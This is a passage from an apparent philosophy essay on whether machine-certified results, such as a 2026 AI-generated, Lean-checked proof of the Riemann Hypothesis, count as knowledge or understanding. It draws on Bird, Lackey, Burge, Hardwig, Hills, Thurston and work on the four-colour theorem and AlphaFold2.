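Lackey also asks what happens if most scientists come to believe the opposite of Dr N.'s finding. It would be odd to say that the community knows the finding while its members give lectures denying it. Povich suggests that Dr N.'s paper undermines their belief, since they could have found it by searching the literature, which is a reliable method. He compares this to a person who could have checked her own memory. The comparison depends on how reliably a search would find the paper, and Swanson's case shows that researchers can miss relevant papers for years.

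Lackey's simplest objection is about an unopened letter. If a friend's written confession to a crime is lying in an unopened envelope on your desk, you are in a position to know about the crime, because you could open the envelope, but you don't know about it yet. Lackey says the scientific community is in the same situation with Dr N.'s paper. Povich thinks this assumes what she needs to prove, and that the paper is more like a memory you aren't currently recalling.

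The memory comparison is reasonable in Dr N.'s case, because a memory is something you once learned. But nobody has learned what an unread machine result says, so it looks much more like the unopened letter. Lackey's objection is therefore stronger against unread machine results than against the example she aimed it at. A defender of Bird could say that a machine check counts as the community opening the letter. That would be plausible for a theorem whose checked statement other programs go on to use, but much less plausible for a file that has only passed a test.

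Some philosophers would avoid the problem by denying that there is any collective knower. In *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, Khalifa and Goldberg treat claims about a community's understanding as loose talk about how its environment helps individual scientists to understand. One could treat claims about collective knowledge the same way, so that "Science knows that *p*" would mean roughly that a scientist who wanted to know whether *p* could easily find out. On this reading, Bird and Lackey agree about most of the facts of Dr N.'s case but disagree about how to describe them.

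### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people who use an opaque system can know that a result is correct even if they can't follow how the system reached it. They called their theory computational reliabilism and developed it for computer simulations. Durán has since applied it to medical AI.

The theory adapts Goldman's reliabilism. If a person believes *p* because of a reliable computer simulation, then the belief is justified, even if the simulation is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. A simulation is reliable if it gives correct results most of the time. Since users can't observe this directly, Durán and Formanek list four indicators of reliability:

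- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real system.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers change the model's assumptions, or use a different model, and see whether the result stays the same.
- **A history of successes and failures.** A method that has worked in many earlier simulations deserves more trust than a new one.
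- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the model is suitable and whether its results make sense.

A program that predicts patients' risk of a heart attack could do well on all four. Doctors can validate its predictions directly by comparing them with what later happened to the patients. A language model's informal proof is harder to assess, because there is nothing to measure it against and a new model has almost no history. Asking the model for the same proof ten times is a weak test of robustness, because it may make the same mistake each time. For a formal proof, the process that matters is the checker, which has a much better record than any language model.

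This theory supports less than Popper's argument does, because it concerns the beliefs of a person who uses a result, and that person must at least have read what the result says. The indicators also require people to run the validation and track the failures, so human attention moves from the individual result to the process that produced it.

Lackey would object to an expert who passes on such a result, because she thinks an expert needs more than entirely second-hand knowledge to assert something. Bird and Hills, in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reply that the division of labour in science makes such assertions inevitable and frequent. This seems right as a description of science. A biologist who cites a statistical theorem has usually not gone through its proof, and few people would accuse her of misconduct.

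A process that is right 99% of the time may be reliable enough to justify a single belief, but it can still be a poor foundation for a body of knowledge in which results build on one another. Suppose a new result depends on 100 earlier ones from the same process, and that their errors are independent. The chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If no person reads the intermediate results, there may be nobody to notice which ones are wrong. Formal checking is valuable partly because it makes errors rare enough for long chains of results to be reliable.

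Reliabilism also gives the person who holds the belief very little credit for its being true, which is the main complaint of virtue epistemologists.

### Results longer than a life

The remaining premise is that somebody could understand the result. Popper held that a book belongs to objective knowledge only if somebody could, "in principle, or virtually", grasp or decipher it, but he didn't say how long that might take.

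A person who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, for sixty years would get through roughly 63 million lines of formal proof. The original Riemann proof is short enough to read in that time, but other computer proofs are far too long. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek published a proof that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². The proof took up 200 terabytes. At 50 characters a line, one person would need nearly four million years to read it.

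People can often shorten a proof, as they did with the Riemann proof, but not always. This is true in any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. If a computer could calculate, from a statement's length, a limit on how long its shortest proof could be, it could decide whether the statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for every statement, so no program can calculate such a limit. Some fairly short theorems therefore have no proof that a person could finish reading.

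Whether those proofs meet Popper's condition depends on who counts as "somebody". He allowed for visitors from outer space, so he can't have meant only people with human lifespans. If a much faster or longer-lived reader is enough, length is no obstacle. But then another AI system might count as a reader too, and the condition would exclude very little that a machine produces. If "somebody" has to be a human working alone, the 200-terabyte proof fails the condition.

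A full set of Popper's logarithm tables could also be too long for anyone to read, but each figure stands on its own, and a person can understand any one of them. The colouring proof is partly like this, because it divides the possible colourings into a vast number of cases and rules them out. Mathematicians understand the method and can inspect any case, although they can't inspect them all. A proof would be different if it were a single chain of reasoning, with millions of steps that each depended on many others and no shorter description of the strategy. Reading a sample of its lines would tell a person almost nothing about why the theorem holds.

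A theorem might be a single sentence that anyone in the field could understand, even if no human being could ever grasp its proof. Popper listed theories and arguments as separate contents of his third world, so the theorem can belong to it whether or not anyone could understand the proof. But a person's only reason to believe the theorem would be the reliability of whatever checked it.

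## The view that knowledge needs a person who holds it

Suppose a computer generated every possible string of text in order of length, ran a proof checker on each one, and kept the valid proofs. Given unlimited time and memory, it would prove every theorem of the checker's axioms, including the Riemann Hypothesis if it follows from them. Nobody would think that starting this program had completed mathematics. Yet its output is true, a very reliable process has checked it, and a person could read any of the shorter proofs. People who think knowledge needs a holder say the output is only a store of correct text, and that a theorem in it becomes knowledge when somebody believes it on good grounds.

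Someone who disagrees could point out that nobody could find anything useful in such a store, whereas a scientist can look up a published result. This answer is reasonable and fits Bird's account of what a scientific community knows. But anyone who gives it concedes that a true and checked text must also be connected to people in some way, which leaves open what the connection has to be.

### Belief and credit

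On the traditional definition of knowledge, somebody has to believe the result. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think a language model cannot be the believer, because it learns patterns in language and forms no beliefs about the world, however large it gets. Daniel Dennett, however, held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer works well for predicting what it does. By that standard, a model that proves theorems probably has some beliefs.

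The belief condition is also too easy for people to meet. Someone could read the main statements of all 372 families in OpenAI's October collection, believe them because OpenAI published them, and so count as holding the whole collection.

Virtue epistemologists hold that knowledge is a success for which the knower deserves some credit, because it comes from the knower's own abilities. These include eyesight and memory as well as acquired traits such as conscientiousness. Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful archer's arrow may hit the target only because one gust of wind blew it off course and a second blew it back. The shot was accurate and skilful, but it wasn't accurate *because* it was skilful. Sosa calls a belief *apt* if it is true because of the believer's competence. He counts apt belief as "animal knowledge", which other animals can have too. Someone who reads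 the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief that isn't apt.

Sosa reserves a higher grade, reflective knowledge, for people who also have a good grasp of how reliable their belief is. In his later work, a person knows something "full well" only if she has judged the risk of error competently and let that judgement guide her, as a good hunter does when choosing which shots to take.

In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) apply these grades to results that AI systems pass to one another without any person following them. They argue that such results reach the animal grade at most, because a proof checker verifies the finished proof but nothing in the process assesses how far to trust the search that found it, or what the search risked by abandoning other approaches. They leave open whether a model has beliefs and allow that a future machine could make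 such assessments.

This argument is weaker for formal proofs than for other results. If a sound checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter how reckless the search was. The remaining risk is that the checker is faulty or the statement is wrong, and Sutherland and the Lean community examined that risk in great detail in November 2026. They seem to know that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, although none of them had followed the whole proof. In a machine-written review of drug trials, however, the search is a large part of the evidence, so a reader who doesn't know which trials the system left out can't tell how much to trust its conclusion.

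Linda Zagzebski holds that knowledge arises from acts of intellectual virtue, and that a virtue includes a motive, the desire to be in contact with reality. A prover and a checker running in a loop have no such desire, so on her account they produce no knowledge, however reliable they are. This excludes machines more firmly than Sosa's account does, but it may also exclude some human knowledge. If the lights go out while you are reading, you know that they have gone out, whether or not you wanted to know anything.

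Duncan Pritchard focuses more on what people can delegate. He compares a calculator to a witness without a mind, which gives an answer but may not show how it was reached. People can delegate calculation to such a device, but not humility, conscientiousness or tenacity, because people must supply the motivation, effort and reflection these require. These virtues also direct how people use their other abilities. A calculator can't make its user care enough to recheck an answer that seems odd.

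All these accounts have trouble with knowledge that comes from somebody else. Lackey describes a visitor to Chicago who asks the first adult he sees for directions to a famous tower and gets perfect ones. The visitor surely knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. If the visitor can know something while earning so little credit, it is hard to deny knowledge to a mathematician who carefully reads a machine's certificate. Sosa answers that people can share the credit, and that a small part is enough for knowledge. For the Riemann proof, though, some of the remaining credit would presumably go to Claude.

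### Rootless explicit knowledge

Polanyi was interested in the skills people need to use anything written down. He pointed out that we can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. A witness who builds a suspect's likeness from drawings of noses and mouths has to match each drawing against the face she remembers, and she can't say how she does that either. A pianist falters when he starts attending to his fingers. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit and concluded that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge."

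A puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 is a good argument for the second half of this claim. A tortoise accepts *A*, and accepts that if *A* is true then *Z* is true, but doesn't accept *Z*. Achilles writes down another rule: anyone who accepts the first two statements must accept *Z*. The tortoise accepts this rule too, but still doesn't accept *Z*. More written rules won't help, because at some point somebody has to know how to use one. A proof checker complicates this argument, since it applies rules without any human skill. Polanyi could answer that people still need skill to build the checker, to see that a formal statement means what they intended, and to decide what a theorem is good for.

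Chuma and colleagues use Polanyi's claim to define "rootless explicit knowledge". An AI result is rootless when three things are true of it:

- It is explicit, so other people can check it.
- There is no record of the route to it that a person can follow step by step.
- Nobody yet has the feel for why it works that they would need to extend it, teach it or judge what it is for.

On this view, to follow the route to a result, a person must be able to work through each step, change one and see what follows, and apply the method to a different problem. To do that, she also needs to know which alternatives the search dropped and why.

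Their simplest example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in the board game Go in 2016. The move looked so strange that some commentators took it for a bug, and AlphaGo's network put the chance of an expert playing it at roughly one in 10,000. AlphaGo kept a record of the possible futures it had considered, but its judgements about them came from neural networks and came without reasons. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scored 200 million positions a second. Nobody could read them all, but each score came from rules that people had written. A language model typically keeps no record like AlphaGo's, and the reasoning it writes out may differ from the way it reached its answer. The second condition is therefore a matter of degree.

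A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which people found using the AI model Fable, became public in July 2026. Roughly, the conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if a certain quantity calculated from the map is a non-zero constant. A short calculation confirms the counterexample. But the mathematician Terence Tao noted that for a typical map of the same degree, 1,329 equations would have to hold with only 360 numbers to adjust, so a blind search is very unlikely to have found it. Anyone with the right training could therefore verify the counterexample on the first day without knowing how it was found.

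A machine check doesn't supply the missing root, and Chuma and colleagues think it can make matters worse. When people had to read a proof to confirm it, they came to understand it along the way. People also have less reason to examine a claim once it has been certified. Chuma and colleagues suggest that this explains why, as Tao observed, problems solved by AI often lead to little follow-up work.

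Chuma and colleagues go too far when they call a rootless result "true but idle", meaning that people can cite it but can't use it as they use other knowledge. The Riemann proof was close to rootless when it came out, but mathematicians could immediately use the theorem in their own work. It is more plausible that people can't yet teach or extend the proof of such a result. Even that can change quickly, and Chuma and colleagues themselves say that a result stops being rootless once somebody acquires the missing understanding.

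They also propose a remedy using VaCoAl, a computer memory they designed. It would store an AI system's proposals as chains of linked records, with a confidence score for each step, so that people can retrace how the system reached them. Two of the four authors work for Shuhari System, the company that makes the hardware. The team has run a software version on records of who taught whom among scholars, but describes its use with AI hypotheses as a proposal it hasn't demonstrated. The team also acknowledges that the commercial chip's speed and power use haven't been benchmarked, and that nothing built on the memory has solved an open problem. The software is proprietary, which makes independent tests difficult. The definition of rootlessness doesn't mention the memory, so none of this counts for or against it.

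### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem first led philosophers to argue about what a person knows when they accept a theorem because a machine certified it. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The mathematicians Appel and Haken proved it in 1976, 124 years after Francis Guthrie raised the question.

Their proof supposes that some map needs five colours and considers the smallest such map. It shows that this map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list, but that none of those arrangements can occur in it, so no map needs five colours. The list contained more than a thousand arrangements, too many to check in practice without a computer.

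Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, recount Appel's memory of an early presentation at which the audience split by age. People over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, and people under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct. The younger group's doubts were partly borne out when an engineering student, Ulrich Schmidt, later found an error in the part of the proof that people had worked out by hand. Appel and Haken judged that the error didn't affect the result.

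Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematics is. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, proofs are traditionally convincing, possible to formalize, and *surveyable*, meaning roughly that a person can go over them. This one isn't surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime. People trust those calculations because of empirical facts about the machine and its program, so running the program is a kind of experiment. Mathematicians know other theorems *a priori*, by reasoning alone, but on Tymoczko's view they know this one *a posteriori*, partly through experience. He concluded that mathematics is open to the same kind of error as the experimental sciences.

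Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the act of checking it. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if you can't follow it, and so is a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side but denied that this was new, since the same is true of calculation by hand. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only a posteriori. He didn't think this made it less certain, because a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

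Tyler Burge gave a more radical answer in 1998. A mathematician partway through a long proof may remember that she established a lemma, or intermediate result, the day before. On Burge's account, she is continuing her earlier reasoning, and that reasoning is her ground for the lemma. She doesn't test her memory and infer from its success rate that the lemma is probably true.

Burge's answer relies on a distinction between two ways for a belief to be reasonable, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* describes as preparing the way for much of his work. A person has *justification* when she can cite good reasons for her belief, but she can have *entitlement* without being able to cite any. Burge thinks people are entitled to rely on memory, and on a computer that carries out human reasoning, unless they have some reason to doubt it. On his account, the four-colour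 program did what the mathematicians who used it would have done by hand, only faster. Their ground for the theorem was the reasoning it carried out, and they didn't need a premise about how reliable computers are, so they knew the theorem a priori. They would have lost their entitlement if they had learned that the computer was malfunctioning, just as a mathematician would if she learned that her memory was failing.

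This answer works only if somebody understands what the computer is doing. If a language model outputs only the claim that a theorem is true, its users can rely only on its track record. A proof checker, by contrast, applies rules that people wrote and could apply themselves. If the model supplies a formal proof and the checker accepts it, people can know the theorem a priori by Burge's standard, even if nobody can follow either the proof or the process that found it.

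They may still know much less than the mathematicians of 1976 did. O. Bradley Bassler distinguishes local surveyability, the ability to check each step of a proof, from global surveyability, the ability to see that the steps together prove the theorem. The four-colour proof was globally but not locally surveyable, since a mathematician could see why dealing with every arrangement on the list would settle the question. When the Riemann proof came out, it lacked local surveyability and most of the global kind too. Somebody who accepted it on 21 November could know that the hypothesis was true and what the checkers had done, but almost nothing about why the argument worked.

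### When the trusted party is a machine

Most people who accept a certified theorem have never examined the checker, so they take it on trust. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that this is not irrational. If *A* has evidence for a claim, and *B* has good reason to believe that *A* has it, then *B* has good reason to believe the claim, even if *B* cannot understand the evidence. If trusting *A* in this way were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them would depend on others for a larger share of their beliefs.

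His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the 99 wouldn't have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results required it.

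Hardwig argues that in such a case, either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, or no individual knows the result and the authors can say only "We know that *p*". Either way, he holds that a sound chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, the team had it collectively, with each member holding a part.

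When people trust a machine's proof, whether the chain ends with a person depends on what counts as the evidence. If the evidence for a theorem is its proof, then no person or group had all the evidence for the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, which makes this case different from the physics paper. But if the evidence is that several sound checkers accepted a proof of the right statement, then Sutherland and anyone who repeated his tests had it, and the chain ends with a person as usual. The physicists also ran their measurements through computers, and Hardwig doesn't suggest that this broke the chain.

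Experts and machines differ more clearly in how trust in them can fail. Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert's word if the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. A proof checker has no motives, but when a company that sells an AI system chooses which results to publish, readers have to consider the company's motives as well as the model's error rate. An expert can also be questioned, withdraw a claim and lose her reputation over it. A language model can write a retraction, but it has no reputation of its own to protect.

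### Whether the dispute is only about a word

A sceptic could say that this dispute is about the word "knowledge". Both sides agree that the Riemann Hypothesis is true, that software has checked the proof thoroughly, and that nobody had read all of it when the checks finished. David Chalmers has suggested testing such disputes by dropping the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. If we called the certified theorem "established" and kept "known" for what some person has grasped, nobody would have to change their mind about the theorem or the checks. Hardwig's choice between vicarious and collective knowledge looks verbal in the same way. The sceptic seems right about much of the argument over belief and credit.

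The argument from responsibility is harder to dismiss. When somebody asserts a claim, other people can ask for the grounds, rely on the claim, and blame the speaker if it turns out to be careless. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024) makes this responsibility part of knowledge itself. On this account, a person has knowledge in the full sense only if she understands why a claim counts as true. Otherwise, she has to keep assessing how reliable her sources are. Within her own field of competence, she has a duty to meet these standards. Quattrociocchi and colleagues likewise want people to remain accountable for judgement. The question of who has these duties remains even if one stops using the word "knowledge".

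Hila also describes language models as reliably transmitting information whose basis people have already established. This description no longer covers every case, since nobody had established the Riemann Hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude did. If anything, such cases make the question of responsibility more pressing, because a new result may have no earlier author who can answer for it.

A person or company can take responsibility for a claim without understanding much about it. OpenAI promises to correct papers that nobody there can explain, and an insurer can pay for damage caused by software it has never read. Such arrangements settle who must correct or pay for a mistake, but they don't ensure that anyone can explain why the claim is true.

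How much that matters depends on what other people are entitled to ask. Other mathematicians can reasonably expect someone who cites the Riemann Hypothesis to say which checks the proof passed, and the public record is enough for that. If a doctor recommends an operation because a program rated a patient's risk as high, the patient can fairly ask why the rating applies to her. It isn't much of an answer to say that the program is usually right. If nobody at the hospital can say more, she may be able to sue someone, but she still won't be able to find out from them whether her case is an exception.

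## The view that what is lost is understanding

Mathematicians can accept that they now know the Riemann Hypothesis is true and still be disappointed by the proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics, like the rest of science, is really about the question "why?", and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A patient with an unexplained risk score could make the same complaint, partly because knowing what makes her risk high might help her lower it.

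The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, describes proofs as giving people both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why the conclusions are true. Mathematicians seldom had to say which they valued more because the same proof usually provided both, but a machine-checked proof can provide certainty without understanding.

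### What understanding consists of

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, defines understanding by what a person can do. Suppose that *q* is the reason why *p* is true. On her account, someone who understands why *p* is true can usually do six things:

- follow another person's explanation of why *p*
- explain why *p* in her own words
- work out *p* from *q*
- work out a similar conclusion, *p*′, from a similar reason, *q*′
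- give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*
- give *q*′ as the explanation when told that *p*′

A small theorem shows how these abilities differ from knowledge. The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². You can see why with a square of dots that has *n* dots on each side. To make the next larger square, you add an L-shaped layer with *n* dots along each of two sides and one in the corner, which is 2*n* + 1 dots, the next odd number. So if you start from a single dot and keep adding the next odd number, you always have a square.

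A pupil who reads this theorem in a reliable textbook knows that it is true. She can use it to work out that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 10,000. But if she can't follow her teacher's drawing of the dots, she has none of Hills's six abilities. A pupil who follows the drawing can, for example, adapt it to the even numbers by starting with a one-by-two rectangle and adding layers in the same way. The rectangles are 1 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 × 4 and so on, so the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1).

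Another pupil might learn the proof by induction. The formula holds for *n* = 1, and *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)², so if it holds for one number it also holds for the next. She can check every line, so she no longer depends on the textbook. She could probably check the formula for even numbers if somebody gave it to her, but she might not be able to find it herself or say where the squares come from. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and someone can verify a proof while understanding only a little of it. Hamami and Morris (2023) argue in *Understanding in Mathematics* that to understand a proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it. The plan here is to build each square from the one before, and the pupil can check the algebra without noticing this.

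Hills's definition is about understanding why one particular thing is true, while Catherine Elgin is more interested in understanding a whole subject. She takes this to mean grasping a body of information that fits together, is grounded in fact, responds to evidence, and lets a person reason and act. Not every part of it has to be true. Physicists understand real gases partly through the "ideal" gas, whose molecules take up no space and don't attract each other, although no such gas exists.

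Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argues that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One of his tests for intelligibility is whether they can see roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. Someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who can only run a simulation may get a more precise figure for the pressure without knowing why it rose.

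Printing an explanation along with each AI result may not make up for the loss of understanding. It would if, as some philosophers think, understanding why something is true is just knowing why it is true. Pritchard's example of a child whose house has burned down suggests that understanding takes more. A parent tells the child that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, but if she has no idea how wiring could start a fire, she doesn't understand why. Someone who reads a model's explanation of a proof could be in the same position. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) warns that when AI polishes a proof too much, it can remove useful difficulties along with the clumsy phrasing, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from."

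### What mathematicians want from a proof

William Thurston, a Fields medallist, gave the best-known statement of this view in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and denied that they were trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses this passage as an epigraph and notes that philosophers of mathematics have traditionally studied the justification of knowledge rather than understanding. Thurston thought the argument over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. In his view, people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true.

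Thurston supported his view with a story from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years most people had left the field. Some mathematicians told him they were advising students to stay away because he was solving all the problems. He came to think that his papers had given people his results without the way of thinking behind them. When he later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought, and that field grew.

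This is one man's account, and the two fields differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence about what makes a field thrive. But it shows that the problem isn't limited to machines. Although Thurston's theorems about foliations were correct and he understood them very well, other people got less from them than he had hoped.

Hadari and Koberda divide what mathematicians do into four "dimensions", of which knowledge is only one. By *knowledge* they mean the results available to the community, along with the arguments and evidence for them. *Understanding* is a clear enough grasp of how a body of ideas is organized to ask useful questions about it. *Making sense* is the slower, larger-scale work of fitting whole theories into the rest of mathematics, which may itself have to change. After Lobachevsky and Bolyai discovered hyperbolic geometry, for example, mathematicians had to revise their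 idea of what geometry was.

*Figuring out* is finding the language and concepts that make a confusing subject intelligible. Hadari and Koberda's example is a seventeen-page handwritten letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil, which started a research programme that has since produced thousands of pages of mathematics. Bessis gives a smaller example in *The fall of the theorem economy*. The hard part of one of his theorems was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express. The proof and the exact statement were not difficult. He adds that research isn't always like this. But when it is, a count of proved theorems measures the easier part of the work.

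These distinctions help identify what was missing on 21 November 2026. The Lean certificate added to mathematical knowledge. Someone might later understand the chain of theta lifts without making sense of it, because they wouldn't yet know how it related to the rest of number theory.

It is less clear that any of the four activities belongs only to people. Alpöge and Claude found a setting in which theta lifts could imitate multiplicity, which looks a lot like figuring something out. A model that can explain a theorem and adapt the argument to new cases would also meet much of Hills's definition of understanding. Hadari and Koberda themselves allow that the production of knowledge, "and perhaps even understanding", may no longer be exclusively human. So people who hold this view need to say that *human* understanding is what matters. Thurston said this, but anyone who cares only about getting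 more theorems could reasonably disagree.

### Whether an unintelligible proof is a proof

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, question whether such a text serves as a proof. For most of history, they argue, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Proofs were *intelligible*, meaning mathematicians could understand them, and *shareable*, meaning they could pass the ideas on to each other. De Toffoli and Duede think proofs needed both properties to justify people's beliefs. A proof is special because it gives a reader reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. In principle, she can check the whole proof herself.

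An obvious objection is that this redefines "proof". The magazine that published the article advertised it as offering a radical new definition. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) begins with David Hilbert's formal definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements. Each statement *B* is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". The definition doesn't mention readers. Lean's logic is more elaborate, but Alpöge's files are clearly proofs of the same general kind.

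De Toffoli and Duede can answer that their meaning of "proof" is the older one. People were proving theorems on blackboards and in textbooks long before anyone had a formal definition of proof, and those proofs were intelligible. Formal proofs were introduced to explain why informal ones could be trusted, since a mathematician could in principle convert a good informal argument into a formal one. On this view, Hilbert described what makes a proof correct, but correctness is not all a proof is for. The difference matters now that AI writes many formal proofs, because mathematicians can have proofs that are correct but that they don't understand.

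This is a fair reply about the history, but it doesn't show that the Lean files aren't a proof. De Toffoli's earlier *Proofs for a Price* (2024) suggests a less dramatic way to settle the matter, because it distinguishes two things that mathematicians already call a "proof". One is a correct argument. The other is an argument that trained people accept as correct, which she calls a "simil-proof" because it may contain an unnoticed mistake. She allows that, on an abstract definition, an argument that no mathematician has considered could be a proof without being a simil-proof. Most of Alpöge's seventeen million lines fit that description fairly well.

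People can still know a theorem when its proof is unintelligible. Duede himself argues this with Davey in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), which applies Burge's account of the four-colour theorem to AI. They conclude that a proof checker people understand can give them *a priori* knowledge of a theorem, even if an opaque system wrote the proof and the proof is far too complex for anyone to check. The complaint about the Riemann proof is therefore best read as one about understanding, and "empty triumph" seems too strong for a theorem that people know and can use.

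Mathematicians can also learn a lot from a proof that is wrong. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable in this way. A good example is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a serious mistake. But Kempe had introduced a method of swapping two colours along a chain of neighbouring regions, which Appel and Haken still relied on nearly a century later.

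Formal proofs can also help people understand. Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that people who formalize mathematics come to understand it better, and that what they write records this understanding. This is plausible when a person has had to decide how to state every definition and intermediate result, but much less so for a library that Claude wrote and nobody has read.

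### Understanding nature with an opaque model

Scientists often use an AI model to learn about something outside it, such as a disease. They might be able to do this without understanding the model, just as an astronomer can study stars without knowing exactly how her camera's software works.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argued that the understanding people can get from a model is usually limited by "link uncertainty" rather than by the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent. One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Even mild preferences can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. People can learn from this model without knowing how it was programmed, but to explain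 segregation in a real city, they need evidence that families there move for such reasons.

Sullivan then compares two neural networks that classify photographs. One distinguishes skin cancers from harmless marks. The link is strong in this case because doctors already have plenty of evidence that a mark's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous. The other network supposedly infers people's sexual orientation from their faces. No comparable evidence supports that link, and the network may have picked up on grooming or pose. The two networks are about equally opaque, but only the skin cancer network gives scientists a good basis for understanding.

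Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's conclusion depends on how much "understanding" requires. If it requires only some grasp of a subject, she is right, but her claim is rather weak. If it requires an ability to explain why something happens, then not understanding the network is a serious limitation. A doctor may have excellent evidence that a network recognizes skin cancer and still be unable to say which features of a particular mark make it suspicious. Schelling's model is different because anyone can see its basic rule without looking at the code. Sullivan does accept that a model can't be opaque at that level.

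AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model, is a good test of both positions. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A blind test in 2020 compared its predictions with shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and most of the predictions were about as accurate as an experiment. AlphaFold2 also gives a confidence score for each part of a protein. There is therefore little link uncertainty, at least for proteins like those in the test. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

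Biologists can use these shapes to explain other things. If they know the shape of a pocket on a protein's surface, they may be able to say why one drug fits into it and another doesn't. An unexplained prediction can thus be part of a good explanation. But AlphaFold2 doesn't explain why the protein folds into that shape. In 2022, Buel and Walters tested it on mutations known to disrupt a protein's structure, and it predicted nearly the same shape as for the unmutated protein. Someone who understood the forces that hold the protein together would have had a better chance of predicting the disruption. Hills requires this ability to handle similar examples for understanding. Sullivan therefore seems right about explaining why a drug fits, while Räz and Beisbart seem right about explaining the folding.

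Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a cognitive scientist, are more concerned that scientists won't notice what they don't understand. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, they described three "illusions of understanding" that AI tools could encourage:

- **Explanatory depth.** Scientists think they understand something better than they do. A biologist with an accurate picture of a protein might feel that she understands why it folds that way.
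- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists think they are considering every hypothesis they could test, but they are considering only those that suit the tool. Users of AlphaFold2 might concentrate on proteins with one stable shape and neglect those that keep changing.
- **Objectivity.** Scientists think the tool has no point of view, or represents all of them. AlphaFold2 learned from proteins that laboratories had chosen to study and had managed to analyse, which aren't a random sample.

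There is decent psychological evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, after trying to explain how the devices worked. In a 2016 study by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, people said they understood a made-up natural phenomenon better if they had been told that scientists could explain it, even though they hadn't heard the explanation. Neither study was about scientists using AI, so Messeri and Crockett's warning is an extrapolation.

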